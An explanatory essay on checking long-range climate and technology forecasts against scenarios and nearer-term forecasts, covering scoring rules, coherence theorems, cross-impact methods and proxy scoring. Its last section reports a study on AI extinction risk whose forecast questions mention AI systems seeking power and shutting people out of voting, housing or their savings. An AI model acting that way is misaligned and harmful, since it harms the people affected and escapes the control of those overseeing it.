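# Checking long-range climate and technology forecasts against scenarios and nearer-term forecasts

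## How a distant forecast is tied to scenarios and nearer dates

Long-range forecasting means giving probabilities for events decades away, such as global warming exceeding 3°C by 2100 or fusion plants selling electricity by 2060. Climate scientists, economists and amateurs on public forecasting websites make such forecasts, and developers now ask language models for them too.

Forecasters improve by learning how their earlier forecasts turned out, and people choosing between forecasters can compare their records. The outcome of a forecast for 2100 will come too late for either purpose. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) discuss this problem for forecasting tournaments, in which participants state probabilities and organisers score them against events. They write that the questions that matter most for policy may take decades to resolve, while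 questions about early indicators resolve quickly but "are of debatable relevance". In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) describe the same problem for AI systems, since finding the true answer to a distant question is "infeasible" when a developer wants to evaluate the model.

However, a forecast for 2100 can be compared today with the forecaster's other views. Someone with a view about 2100 usually also has views about emissions in 2050, how those emissions would affect the climate, and how much warming will have happened by 2080. Probability theory limits which combinations of these views are consistent.

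### Forecasts, projections and scores

*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines a probabilistic forecast as a probability distribution over the possible outcomes of a future event. The examples below are all yes-or-no questions, for which the forecast is a single probability.

Climate models mostly produce projections rather than forecasts. The World Bank, on its climate knowledge portal, defines a climate projection as the simulated response of the climate to a scenario of future emissions or concentrations. It distinguishes projections from predictions because projections depend on assumptions "that may or may not be realized". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines a scenario in its glossary, *AR6 SYR Annex I*, as a plausible description of how the future may develop, based on a consistent set of assumptions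 about factors such as prices and the rate of technological change. It adds that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". So a model run that ends at 4°C under a high-emissions scenario does not estimate how likely high emissions are.

A conditional forecast is the probability of an outcome if a given scenario occurs. It resembles a projection, but the forecaster has to allow for whatever else tends to come with the scenario. For example, a forecast conditional on high emissions in 2050 should account for climate policy probably also being weak in the 2060s, whereas a modeller making a projection fixes the later emissions by assumption.

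Forecasts should be scored with a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. The most familiar is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). The score is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.

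To see why the rule is proper, suppose the event's true probability is q. The expected score of a forecast p is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The forecaster cannot change the first term, and the second is zero only when p equals q. An error of 0.1 therefore adds 0.01 to the expected score. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) includes the same figure. This is small compared with the effect of luck in any single outcome, so serious comparisons of forecasters use many questions.

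### An example with four numbers

Let S be the statement "emissions in 2050 are above today's level" and Y the statement "warming exceeds 3°C by 2100". A forecaster answers four questions. The numbers are illustrative.

| Forecast | Probability |
|---|---|
| S, emissions in 2050 above today's level: P(S) | 0.4 |
| Y on the supposition that S occurs: P(Y given S) | 0.7 |
| Y on the supposition that S does not occur: P(Y given not-S) | 0.1 |
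| Y, asked about alone (the direct forecast): P(Y) | 0.5 |

Warming above 3°C can come about in a world where S has happened or in a world where it has not, and there is no other way. The chance of S and Y together is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. The chance of Y without S is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. Adding them gives the probability of Y that the first three answers commit the forecaster to, the implied forecast:

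P(Y) = P(S) × P(Y given S) + P(not-S) × P(Y given not-S) = 0.28 + 0.06 = 0.34.

This is the law of total probability. The direct forecast was 0.5, so the forecaster's two answers to the same question differ by 0.16, and at least one of the four numbers has to change. Paleka and colleagues use this law, among other rules, in automated checks on language models.

The forecaster can't tell from the arithmetic alone which number is wrong. They could lower the direct forecast to 0.34, raise the probability of S from 0.4 to about 0.67, or raise the probability of Y without S from 0.1 to about 0.37. Each change reflects a different opinion about the world. Raising the probability of Y with S from 0.7 would not be enough by itself, since even a probability of 1 brings the implied forecast only to 0.46.

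In *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, Molly (2025) describes an expert who first puts an event at about 10%, then considers a related event and what it would mean if it did or didn't happen, and arrives by the same algebra at 13%. Molly takes the change as a sign that the related event is probably worth asking about. If the expert decomposed the question badly, though, the first guess may have been the better one.

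A looser check doesn't require a probability for S. The implied forecast is a weighted average of the two conditional forecasts, so a consistent direct forecast must lie between them, here between 0.1 and 0.7. The forecaster's 0.5 passes, but a direct forecast of 0.8 would fail however likely S was. This check is useful when a forecaster will give forecasts conditional on a scenario but refuses to estimate the scenario's probability.

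### Nearer dates and later forecasts

If fusion plants sell electricity by 2050, they will also have done so by 2060. The probability that something happens by a date therefore cannot fall as the date moves later, and a forecaster who gives 0.30 for 2050 and 0.25 for 2060 has made a mistake. Paleka and colleagues list the more general rule that when one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first.

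The rule applies to "by 2100", meaning at any time up to then, but not to "in 2100". On what the IPCC calls an overshoot pathway, warming exceeds a given level and later returns to it or below it, so warming could be above 3°C in 2080 and under 3°C in 2100. Because Y uses "by", a forecaster who gives it 0.34 cannot give more than 0.34 to the same threshold by 2080.

A person's forecasts must also be consistent with the ones they will make later. Under the martingale rule, today's probability for an event must equal the expected value of one's later probability for it. Someone who expects to put the probability at 40% next year therefore already has a reason to put it at 40% now. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) uses the example of someone who watches two tosses of a fair coin and estimates the chance of two heads. The estimate starts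 at 25%, and the first toss moves it to 50% or zero with equal chances, which average 25%. The estimate is sure to move, but nobody can predict the direction.

In the running example, suppose that by 2050 the forecaster learns whether S has happened and nothing else relevant. The probability of Y then has a 0.4 chance of moving to 0.7 and a 0.6 chance of moving to 0.1. The average is again 0.34, because the law of total probability is the martingale rule applied to a single piece of news. A forecaster who gives Y a probability of 0.5 today but accepts the other three numbers is implicitly expecting to lower it by 0.16 on average. In reality, the forecaster will by 2050 have learned much more than whether S has happened. The 0.7 is then the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold if S has happened, and the overall average is still 0.34.

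Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, give the rule an exact form. They call a series of forecasts for one event, revised as information comes in, calibrated if each forecast equals the probability of the event given that forecast and all the earlier ones. They prove that this holds exactly when the series, with the actual outcome added as its last entry, is a martingale. The outcome must be included because a forecaster who answers 0.5 every year until 2099 never drifts but may still be badly wrong.

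A forecast that fusion will arrive by 2060 should usually fall as the years pass without it. This does not violate the rule that today's forecast should equal the average of the possible later forecasts, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the forecast is 0.5 now, and fusion has the same chance of arriving in each remaining year if it has not already arrived. Halfway to 2060, there is a 0.29 chance that fusion has arrived, in which case the probability is 1. Otherwise, the probability has fallen to 0.29. The jump to 1 in some futures offsets the slow decline in the others, so the average is 0.29 × 1 + 0.71 × 0.29, which is 0.5 after rounding.

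### Where the comparison breaks down

The sum that gave 0.34 works because S and not-S cover every possibility and never overlap. Published scenarios seldom have both properties. The standard set in climate research is the shared socio-economic pathways (SSPs). The IPCC's glossary describes them as five families of social and economic development, which modellers combine with various levels of radiative forcing (the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap) at the end of the century. According to *IPCC Scenarios*, a summary by the science magazine Cosmos, emissions reach net zero by about 2050 on the lowest of five main paths and by about 2075 on the next. On the middle path they rise slightly, decline after 2050 and do not reach net zero this century. They double by 2100 on the second-highest path and more than triple on the highest.

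None of these paths describes a world that reaches net zero in 2090, and the paths don't come with probabilities. In that summary, three of the five paths have emissions in 2050 above their starting level, but this doesn't mean S has a 60% chance, because the count depends on which paths the modellers chose to draw. Looser storylines can overlap. "Solar power gets very cheap" and "governments sign a strict treaty" can both come true, so adding probabilities across the two would count some futures twice.

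When scenarios leave out some possible futures, they only narrow the implied forecast to a range. Suppose three scenarios have probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, and conditional forecasts for Y of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. Together they contribute 0.32. The remaining 0.2 of probability covers futures that nobody has described, in which Y might be impossible or certain, so the implied forecast could be anything from 0.32 to 0.52. A direct forecast of 0.5 would pass the check. Dividing the whole range of some measurable quantity into scenarios avoids these gaps. S and not-S do this with emissions in 2050, once someone has fixed a figure and a data source for "today's level". But scenarios made this way are coarse. Not-S includes both a world just under today's emissions and a world at net zero, so the forecaster's 0.1 for not-S is an average over both.

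The other trap is that a conditional forecast can't be checked if its condition never comes true. *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) explains the format that Metaculus, a public forecasting website, launched for conditional questions. Forecasters give two probabilities for a "child" question, one for each answer to a "parent" question. In the site's example, the parent question is whether Microsoft's search engine Bing will reach a 5% market share by March 2024, and the child is whether the market value of Alphabet, Google's owner, will fall below $1 trillion. The community gave 56% if Bing reached the mark and 44% if it did not. Metaculus scores only the forecast whose condition comes true, so if Bing falls short, the 56% is void. Paleka and colleagues likewise allow conditional questions to resolve as "None" as well as yes or no.

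Voiding a conditional forecast when its condition fails is the only fair treatment, since nobody observes the world in which the condition held, but it weakens the incentive to think hard. Suppose the forecaster believes the probability given scenario S is 0.7 but reports 0.9. If S happens, the exaggeration adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the expected penalty. Since S has a 0.4 chance, it adds 0.016 before anyone knows whether S will happen. For a scenario with a 1% chance, it would add 0.0004. The score is still proper in both cases, but a careless answer about an improbable scenario barely raises the expected penalty, and planners often most want to hear about improbable scenarios.

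### What the year 2050 can score

In 2050, the forecast of 0.4 will get a Brier score of (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 if emissions are above today's level and 0.4² = 0.16 if they are not. A forecast of 0.5 would score 0.25 in either case. Even if 0.4 was exactly the right probability, its expected score is 0.24, which is only 0.01 better, so this one result is little evidence of skill.

The other numbers are not scored in 2050. If S has happened by then, the 0.1 is void, and the 0.7 is scored in 2100 or when warming passes 3°C, whichever comes first. If S has not happened, the 0.7 is void, and the 0.1 is scored at that later point. The direct forecast is scored then in either case. Suppose a second forecaster also gave S a probability of 0.4, but gave Y a probability of 0.3 whether or not emissions rose. The two forecasters would receive the same score in 2050, even though they disagree by 40 percentage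 points about how likely 3°C is in a high-emissions world.

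## The view that inconsistent forecasts can be faulted today

The forecaster in the running example directly gives Y, warming above 3°C by 2100, a probability of 0.5, but their other forecasts imply 0.34. People who favour consistency checks think this counts against the forecaster now, much as a bad score would in 2100. Their best argument is a theorem that for any inconsistent set of forecasts, some consistent set scores better however the world turns out, so the forecaster has given up some accuracy for no gain.

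### A worse score in every possible world

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, describe two arguments by the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti. One treats forecasts as prices for bets. A forecaster who gives Y a probability of 0.5 should be willing to pay €50 for a ticket worth €100 if Y happens, and just as willing to sell one at that price. Suppose an opponent sells the forecaster this ticket, then buys three others at the forecaster's own prices:

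- a €100 ticket on Y for €70, with a refund if S (higher emissions in 2050) does not happen
- a €100 ticket on Y for €10, with a refund if S does happen
- a ticket for €24 that pays €60 if S happens

The payouts on Y cancel. If S happens, the forecaster has spent €50, taken in €70 and €24, and paid out €60. If S does not happen, the forecaster has spent €50 and taken in €10 and €24. The forecaster loses €16 either way, which matches the 0.16 gap between the two forecasts of Y. That loss is a guaranteed profit for whoever takes the other side of the bets, and Paleka and colleagues use this kind of profit to measure how inconsistent a language model is.

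De Finetti had doubts about the betting argument because a forecaster might adjust the prices after guessing what the opponent believed. His other argument involves no opponent and scores a set of forecasts by the sum of their squared errors, which is the sum of their Brier scores. One set dominates another if its total would be lower in every possible world.

The fusion forecaster who gave 0.30 for electricity sales by 2050 and 0.25 for 2060 can be represented as a point in a square, with the 2050 forecast on the horizontal axis and the 2060 forecast on the vertical one. Three corners of the square are possible outcomes: fusion by neither date (0, 0), by 2060 only (0, 1), or by both (1, 1). The fourth corner, fusion by 2050 but not by 2060, is impossible. Consistent forecasts fill the triangle between the three possible corners, and the point (0.30, 0.25) lies just outside it. Moving to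 the nearest point of the triangle, (0.275, 0.275), brings the forecast closer to all three corners. The total Brier score is the squared distance to the corner that comes true, so the move improves the score whichever outcome occurs. The total falls from 0.153 to 0.151 if fusion arrives by neither date, from 0.653 to 0.601 if it arrives between 2050 and 2060, and from 1.053 to 1.051 if it arrives by 2050.

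Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove that under any continuous proper scoring rule, not just the Brier score, every inconsistent set of forecasts has a consistent set that dominates it. Their proof also moves the forecast to the nearest consistent point, but with a measure of distance that suits the rule (a Bregman divergence). They also show that the theorem holds if each question has its own scoring rule. Someone who cares ten times as much about 2100 as about 2050 can weight the scores accordingly, and some consistent set will still dominate the inconsistent one, though perhaps a different set. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) gives an argument for consistency under much weaker conditions, without requiring the total score to be a sum of separate scores.

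The theorem by Predd and colleagues covers only unconditional forecasts. The running example also has two conditional forecasts, one of which will be void. Schervish and colleagues extend the result to this case, again for continuous proper scoring rules. The table compares the original forecasts with a consistent set that dominates them, listing both in the order S, Y, Y given S and Y given not-S.

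| What happens | Original set (0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.1) | Consistent set (0.44, 0.433, 0.754, 0.18) |
|---|---|---|
| S and Y | 0.70 | 0.696 |
| S without Y | 1.10 | 1.070 |
| Y without S | 1.22 | 1.187 |
| Neither | 0.42 | 0.413 |

For example, if S and Y both happen, the original forecasts of S, Y, and Y given S are off by 0.6, 0.5, and 0.3. The squares of these errors add up to 0.70.

The improvement is certain but small, between 0.004 and 0.033, while the original total can vary from 0.42 to 1.22 through luck alone. A critic could fairly say that a forecaster with good judgment and slightly inconsistent numbers will beat a consistent one with poor judgment. This is compatible with the theorem, which compares a forecaster's forecasts only with a better version of the same forecasts.

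Like the sum that gave 0.34, the theorem doesn't show which number was wrong. The dominating set raises the probability of S to 0.44, but 0.4 may have been an excellent forecast. Slightly different sets would also dominate, since every improvement in the table is large enough to allow small changes. The most obvious repair, keeping the other three numbers and lowering the direct forecast to 0.34, does not dominate. It makes the total worse whenever Y happens (0.89 instead of 0.70 if S happens too) and better whenever Y doesn't. It may still be the right repair for someone who trusts the other three numbers, but the theorem doesn't support it.

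Predd and colleagues also prove the converse, that no other set of forecasts dominates a consistent one. So under these scoring rules, inconsistency is the only fault anyone can prove from the numbers alone, before any outcome is known. A forecaster who answers 0.5 to all four questions passes the consistency check, however little they know.

### How scenario planners used the idea

Planners wanted consistent sets of forecasts because they were asking experts about many events that affected one another, and the answers didn't fit together. Gordon (1994), in *Cross-Impact Method*, traces the technique he helped invent to 1966, when he and Olaf Helmer asked whether forecasts could take account of how future events interact. An early version was a promotional card game called Future, which Kaiser Aluminum gave away. Each card described an event and its probability. Players rolled a twenty-sided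 die to decide whether the event happened, and the back of the card listed the resulting changes to the probabilities of other events.

Gordon and Hayward turned this into a computer program in 1968. It picked events in random order, decided each by chance, adjusted the probabilities of the rest, and repeated this many times. The share of runs in which an event occurred became its new probability. At first, experts rated each influence from −10 to +10. In later versions, they gave conditional probabilities, which were converted to odds. In one of Gordon's examples, an event has a probability of 0.25, or 0.60 if a second event occurs. The odds rise from 0.33 to 1.5, so the program multiplies the first event's odds by 4.5 whenever the second one happens.

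Conditional probabilities also made it possible to check whether an expert's judgments were consistent. Gordon imagines 100 futures in which one event happens 50 times and another 60 times. Both events must happen in at least 10 of these futures and can happen together in at most 50, so the probability of the first event given the second has to lie between 0.17 and 0.83. An expert who accepts the first two probabilities but puts the conditional probability at 0 has made a mistake in at least one of the three. Gordon lets the participants decide which judgment to change, and considers what they learn from doing so one of the method's main benefits.

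This check would miss the mistake in the running example. If S has a probability of 0.4 and Y has a probability of 0.5, the probability of Y given S can be anything from 0 to 1, so 0.7 passes. The conflict appears only because the forecaster also gave a probability for Y without S.

The French method SMIC 74 required both conditional forecasts. Duperrin, Godet and Puiseux (1975) applied their method to the future of nuclear power in Western Europe in *Les scénarios du développement de l’énergie nucléaire à l’horizon 2000*. They objected that earlier cross-impact programs gave a different answer for each adjustment formula, and that the adjusted probabilities were often still inconsistent.

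1. The planners choose a few events with clear thresholds. Here there were six, to be judged as of 2000. One was nuclear consumption of at least five tonnes of coal equivalent per person a year. Another was laws so strict that companies could build nuclear plants only underground or out at sea.
2. Each expert gives the probability of every event, and its probability if each of the others does or does not happen. With six events, that makes 6 + 30 + 30 = 66 numbers. Eighteen experts took part.
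3. The planners list every combination of events. Six yes-or-no events make 64 scenarios, which cover all the possibilities without overlapping. Any probabilities for the 64 scenarios that add up to 1 are consistent, and so is everything calculated from them.
4. A computer searches for the 64 probabilities that best match the expert's answers. For each pair of events it multiplies the expert's probability for one by the conditional probability of the other, which gives the chance that both happen. It compares this with the total probability of the scenarios in which both happen, and does the same for one event happening without the other. It then minimises the sum of the squared differences.
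5. The planners calculate the six probabilities and the 60 conditional ones again from the scenarios, and compare them with what the expert said.

The method matches these products rather than the conditional probabilities because the chance that two events both happen is a sum of scenario probabilities. This makes the search a standard optimisation problem.

Duperrin and colleagues print one expert's answers in full. Asked directly, the expert gave strict anti-nuclear laws a probability of 0.70. Using the law of total probability, we can calculate five more forecasts of the same event from the expert's other answers, each by conditioning on a different one of the other events.

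| Other event | Its probability | Laws if it happens | Laws if it does not | Implied forecast of laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High nuclear consumption | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Rapid income growth | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| A politically united Europe | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Quality of life put before growth | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Success of new energy sources | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

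All five are below 0.70. The answers about a united Europe are the strangest, because the expert thought the laws were unlikely whether or not Europe united, but likely overall. The program lowered the overall probability of the laws to 0.54. It also raised their probability from 0.1 to 0.54 with a united Europe and from 0.3 to 0.55 without one, so European unity now made almost no difference. This conflict is far more serious than the 0.16 in the running example, and the program resolved it in favor of the four answers that roughly agreed, over the other two.

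Climate researchers have since applied a related method, cross-impact balances, to socioeconomic scenarios. Experts rate how strongly each development promotes or hinders the others, and a program searches for internally consistent combinations. The method uses no probabilities, so it can rule out contradictory scenarios but can't estimate how likely the remaining ones are.

### Why people give inconsistent answers

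An event can't be less probable than the same event with extra details attached. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional vs. Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people often rate the detailed version as more probable when the details make a good story. They called this the conjunction fallacy, and some of their experiments used forecasts.

In April 1982 they asked 245 Canadian undergraduates about events in the following year. Half judged the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half judged the probability of a Californian earthquake causing a flood that drowned as many. The earthquake version describes only one way such a flood could happen, but its average estimate was 3.1%, against 2.2% for any flood at all. (Both averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.)

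Professionals did no better. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul that July, Tversky and Kahneman put similar questions to 115 participants, most of them analysts who forecast for a living. One group gave an average probability of 0.14% to a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983. Another group gave 0.47% to a Russian invasion of Poland together with the suspension. The effect was smaller for a question about energy, where the averages were 0.22% for a 30% drop in American oil consumption and 0.36% for the same drop along with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Tversky and Kahneman suspected the gap was narrower because a large drop in consumption already makes people think of high prices.

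Their explanation is that people naturally ask how likely an effect is once its cause is in place. A Russian invasion would make a break in relations quite likely, and this raises people's estimate of the chance that both events will happen, even though the invasion itself is improbable. A detailed climate scenario could mislead in the same way. "Crop failures lead to a strict treaty, and emissions reach net zero by 2060" may sound more likely than "emissions reach net zero by 2060", although it describes only one of many ways that emissions could reach net zero by then.

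Different people judged the short and long versions of these forecasts, so no single forecaster contradicted themselves. A planner who sees only the detailed scenario has nothing to compare it with, so a consistency check can catch the error only if someone also asks about the outcome without the details.

People also give more consistent answers when they estimate the parts first. In another experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure can't be larger than the first, but 65% of the students gave a larger number. When students first had to estimate how many of the men were over 55, the error rate fell to 31%. Asking for numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages reduced it to 25%, and doing both reduced it to 11%. The heart attack questions are simpler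 than forecasts for 2100, so these methods may improve such forecasts less.

Duperrin and colleagues warn that experts making conditional forecasts confuse the probability of a cause given its effect with the probability of the effect given its cause. Asked how likely it is to be raining if someone has an open umbrella, a person may answer how likely umbrellas are when it rains. Experts can also contradict themselves by changing the order in which they imagine events. An expert may think that an ecological disaster would make a draconian environmental law more likely, and that such a law would make a disaster less likely. Each opinion is sensible, but they contradict each other as probabilities over the same period. If a disaster raises the probability of a law, then learning that a law has passed must raise the probability of a disaster, since a disaster prompted the law in some of the futures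 that have one. The expert has imagined the disaster first for one question and the law first for the other. Forecasters could make the same mistake on questions about carbon taxes and extreme weather, and giving the two events different dates would avoid it.

Moskowitz and Sarin (1983), in *Improving the Consistency of Conditional Probability Assessments for Forecasting and Decision Making*, tested such judgments in several controlled settings and found frequent violations of probability theory. People's consistency depended partly on whether they reasoned from cause to effect or from effect to cause. Using a table of the probabilities of each combination of events significantly reduced the number of inconsistent answers. For the running example, the table would have four cells: 0.28 for S and Y, 0.12 for S without Y, 0.06 for Y without S, and 0.54 for neither. A forecaster who fills these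 in can see that the two cells with Y add up to 0.34, and would have to change one of them to justify a probability of 0.5 for Y.

### Whether an algorithm should repair the numbers

When answers still conflict, an analyst can ask the forecaster to reconsider or let a program find the nearest consistent set. Programs are quick, but they can spread an error from a bad judgment to good ones. Suppose the forecaster thought carefully about emissions and each scenario, but gave a direct forecast of 0.5 without much thought. A program that weights all four numbers equally and minimizes the sum of the squared changes moves them to about 0.45 for S, 0.41 for Y, 0.74 for Y given S and 0.15 for Y given not-S. This corrects only about half the error in the direct forecast and makes the three careful judgments worse.

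Repairs can also add opinions that nobody expressed. The French expert had given a probability of 0.1 that society would put quality of life before growth if new energy sources failed. SMIC 74 changed this to 0.001, and Duperrin and colleagues concluded that the success of new energy appeared to be necessary for that choice, which is a stronger claim than the expert had made. The program also gave only 15 of the 64 scenarios a nonzero probability, though an expert who answers questions about pairs of events has not called any complete scenario impossible.

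Duperrin and colleagues justify the procedure by assuming that the expert's inconsistent answers reflect a consistent overall opinion that the expert has never put into words. This is plausible when the conflicts are small and look like noise. It's harder to believe about someone whose forecasts of one event range from 0.22 to 0.70. Such a person may not have made up their mind, in which case the program produces an opinion they don't yet hold.

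Defenders of repair reply that the program can weight judgments by confidence, so that doubtful numbers change more than trusted ones. Suppose the forecaster thinks the direct forecast is typically off by three times as much as each of the others. Dividing each squared change by the square of its typical error then gives about 0.354 for Y, 0.410 for S, 0.707 for Y given S and 0.110 for Y given not-S. Most of the correction now falls on the direct forecast, and the other three numbers hardly change.

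Some evidence supports trusting the conditional answers more than the direct one. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) reports that probabilities calculated from conditional judgments were more accurate than direct ones, and changed less when people answered the same questionnaire again. It attributes this to combining several judgments, which reduces random errors and makes extreme answers less common. Errors shared by all the judgments would not cancel. A forecaster who underestimates how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases will probably set both conditional answers, 0.7 and 0.1, too low, which makes the implied forecast too low as well.

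Weighting therefore answers the objection only if the weights are good, and weights based on confidence may not be, because people can be confident and wrong. Gordon's practice of returning the conflict to the participants is slower but safer, because they may remember a reason for one of the numbers that isn't available to the program. If an algorithm has to resolve the conflict, it would be better to base the weights on past accuracy on each type of question than on the forecaster's own confidence. Forecasters can build up a record of accuracy for emissions a few years ahead, but not for warming by 2100.

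## The view that near-term outcomes carry part of the answer

A forecaster who answers 0.5 to every question is perfectly consistent, so exposing their lack of skill requires evidence from actual outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a research group that includes Karger and Tetlock, thinks some useful evidence will arrive long before 2100. Its researchers look for near-term questions whose answers should change a distant forecast, ask people how much each answer would change theirs, and hope to return to those people once the answers are known. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) gives a climate example. Someone who wants to know whether climate change will kill or displace more than 2 billion people by 2100 would learn something from the average global temperature in 2040. It is harder to say how much they would learn, and the case for this approach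 depends on that.

### Scoring today's forecast against a later one

Let p0 be today's forecast of Y, and p1 a forecast of Y that someone makes in 2050. The Brier score of p0 is (p0 − Y)², with Y equal to 1 or 0, and we may have to wait until 2100 to compute it. But we can write p0 − Y as (p0 − p1) + (p1 − Y), and squaring this gives

(p0 − Y)² = (p0 − p1)² + (p1 − Y)² + 2(p0 − p1)(p1 − Y).

Suppose p1 is calibrated, so that among all cases with the same p0 and p1, Y happens a fraction p1 of the time. Then p1 − Y averages zero within each such group, and the last term vanishes in expectation:

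E(p0 − Y)² = E(p0 − p1)² + E(p1 − Y)².

The second term on the right doesn't involve p0, so it adds the same amount to every forecaster's expected score. Ranking today's forecasters by their squared distance from p1 therefore gives, in expectation, the same order as ranking them by their scores once the outcome is known.

In the running example, the implied forecast is 0.34, and p1 is 0.7 if S (higher emissions in 2050) happens and 0.1 if it doesn't. The equation becomes 0.2244 = 0.0864 + 0.138. Learning whether S happens removes 0.0864 of the 0.2244, or about 39% of the uncertainty about Y. The forecaster's direct answer of 0.5 has an expected squared distance from p1 of 0.112, which is 0.0256 more than the implied forecast's. Its expected score in 2100 is worse by the same amount.

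Scoring against p1 also reduces the role of luck, because p1 varies less than Y. Over many independent questions like this one, an organiser scoring against p1 would need only about 39% as many questions as one scoring against Y to tell the two forecasters apart with the same confidence.

All of this requires p1 to be right on average. Suppose that by 2050 people have become too pessimistic, and say 0.8 or 0.2 where they should say 0.7 or 0.1. The forecast of 0.34 then gets an expected proxy score of 0.0964 and the forecast of 0.5 gets 0.0900, so the worse forecaster gets the better (lower) score. This happens because the forecast closer to the average of p1 gets the better expected score. Since 0.42 is halfway between 0.34 and 0.5, any upward bias of more than 0.08 reverses the ranking. Asking more questions with the same bias would only make the organiser more confident in the wrong answer.

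Bias also gives forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs, because one who expects p1 to be too high scores best by reporting the inflated number. Witkowski and co-authors (2017) gave the name "proper proxy scoring rules" to scores that use a stand-in for the outcome but still reward honesty. Squared-error scoring rewards honesty only if forecasters expect the stand-in to be unbiased. The stand-in must also come from someone else, because forecasters scored against their own later opinions could get a perfect score by never changing them.

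For questions that resolve within a year or two, organisers can check whether past late forecasts were calibrated. Nobody has a comparable record for forecasts made 50 years before the outcome, so the assumption behind the equation is hardest to check for the questions where a proxy would be most useful.

### How much an answer is worth

The equation suggests a way to choose near-term questions, which is to ask how much of the uncertainty each would remove. McCaslin and colleagues use a similar measure based on logarithms. If U is the distant outcome and C the near-term event, the value of information is

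VOI = P(C) × D(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not-C) × D(P(U given not-C), P(U)),

where D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The formula weights the size of each possible update by its probability, so a shocking event that almost certainly won't happen usually gets a low value. The result is how much learning C is expected to improve the forecaster's logarithmic score on U.

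No question is worth more than learning whether U is true, which is worth −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), where p is P(U). McCaslin and colleagues report each question's value as a percentage of this maximum. Without this scaling, every question would seem nearly worthless to someone who already thinks U is extremely unlikely. In the running example, S is worth 31% of the maximum. The figure was 39% with squared errors because the two scores weight errors differently.

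Inconsistent answers can distort the measure. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* doesn't require the four probabilities to agree. It treats a conflict between them as a sign that thinking about C changed the forecaster's mind, and so that C is informative. But suppose someone gives Y a probability of 0.5 when asked directly, and 0.34 both with and without S. Their conditional answers imply that S has no bearing on Y, yet the formula gives S 7.5% of the maximum value. McCaslin and colleagues avoid this by asking only for P(U), P(C) and P(U given C), which together determine the fourth probability. As a result, they can detect only gross contradictions, where the chance of C and U together exceeds the chance of U. Their forecasters often made this mistake at first.

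### The conditional trees study

McCaslin and colleagues tried the method between May 2022 and October 2023. The distant question was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. They interviewed 24 people for about an hour each. Of these, 21 were experts, most of whom worked on AI risk, and three were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record on short-range questions. The interviewers asked for events with at least a 10% chance that would greatly change the person's forecast, usually one for each of three dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

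A separate team turned the answers into 75 questions, most with precise criteria. For example, one interviewee worried about AI systems preventing many people from controlling their own lives. The resulting question lists several ways this could happen by 2030, including AI systems keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a democracy's national election.

Eight superforecasters, all sceptical about the risk, gave one-minute judgments on the questions, which helped the researchers choose a smaller set. The superforecasters then rated 13 of the new questions more carefully, along with ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Eleven experts who were more worried about AI rated some of the same questions. The table shows some of the results as average percentages of the maximum value.

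| Near-term event | By | Superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the global response doesn't reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of voting, travel, housing or their savings | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system that has sought power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
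| No AI system is both highly capable and demonstrably aligned with human aims | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| An AI passes the Turing test set out in a well-known bet (platform question) | 2030 | 0.27% | 0.15% |

Superforecasters rated nine of the 13 new questions above all ten platform questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the platform ones (p = .025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Platforms don't choose questions for their bearing on human extinction, as McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge, so it is not very surprising that people who looked for such questions found better ones.

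The absolute values are less encouraging. The superforecasters' best question, at 6.34% of the maximum value, doesn't resolve until 2050. Their best question for 2030 reached 3.55% mostly because of one person, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise their forecast of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That person's answer was worth 25% of the maximum, while the other seven average about 0.5%. Without it, the average value of the new 2030 questions would fall from about 1.2% to 0.8%. The platform questions for 2030 average about 0.1%, so the new questions would keep a clear advantage, though perhaps not a ninefold one.

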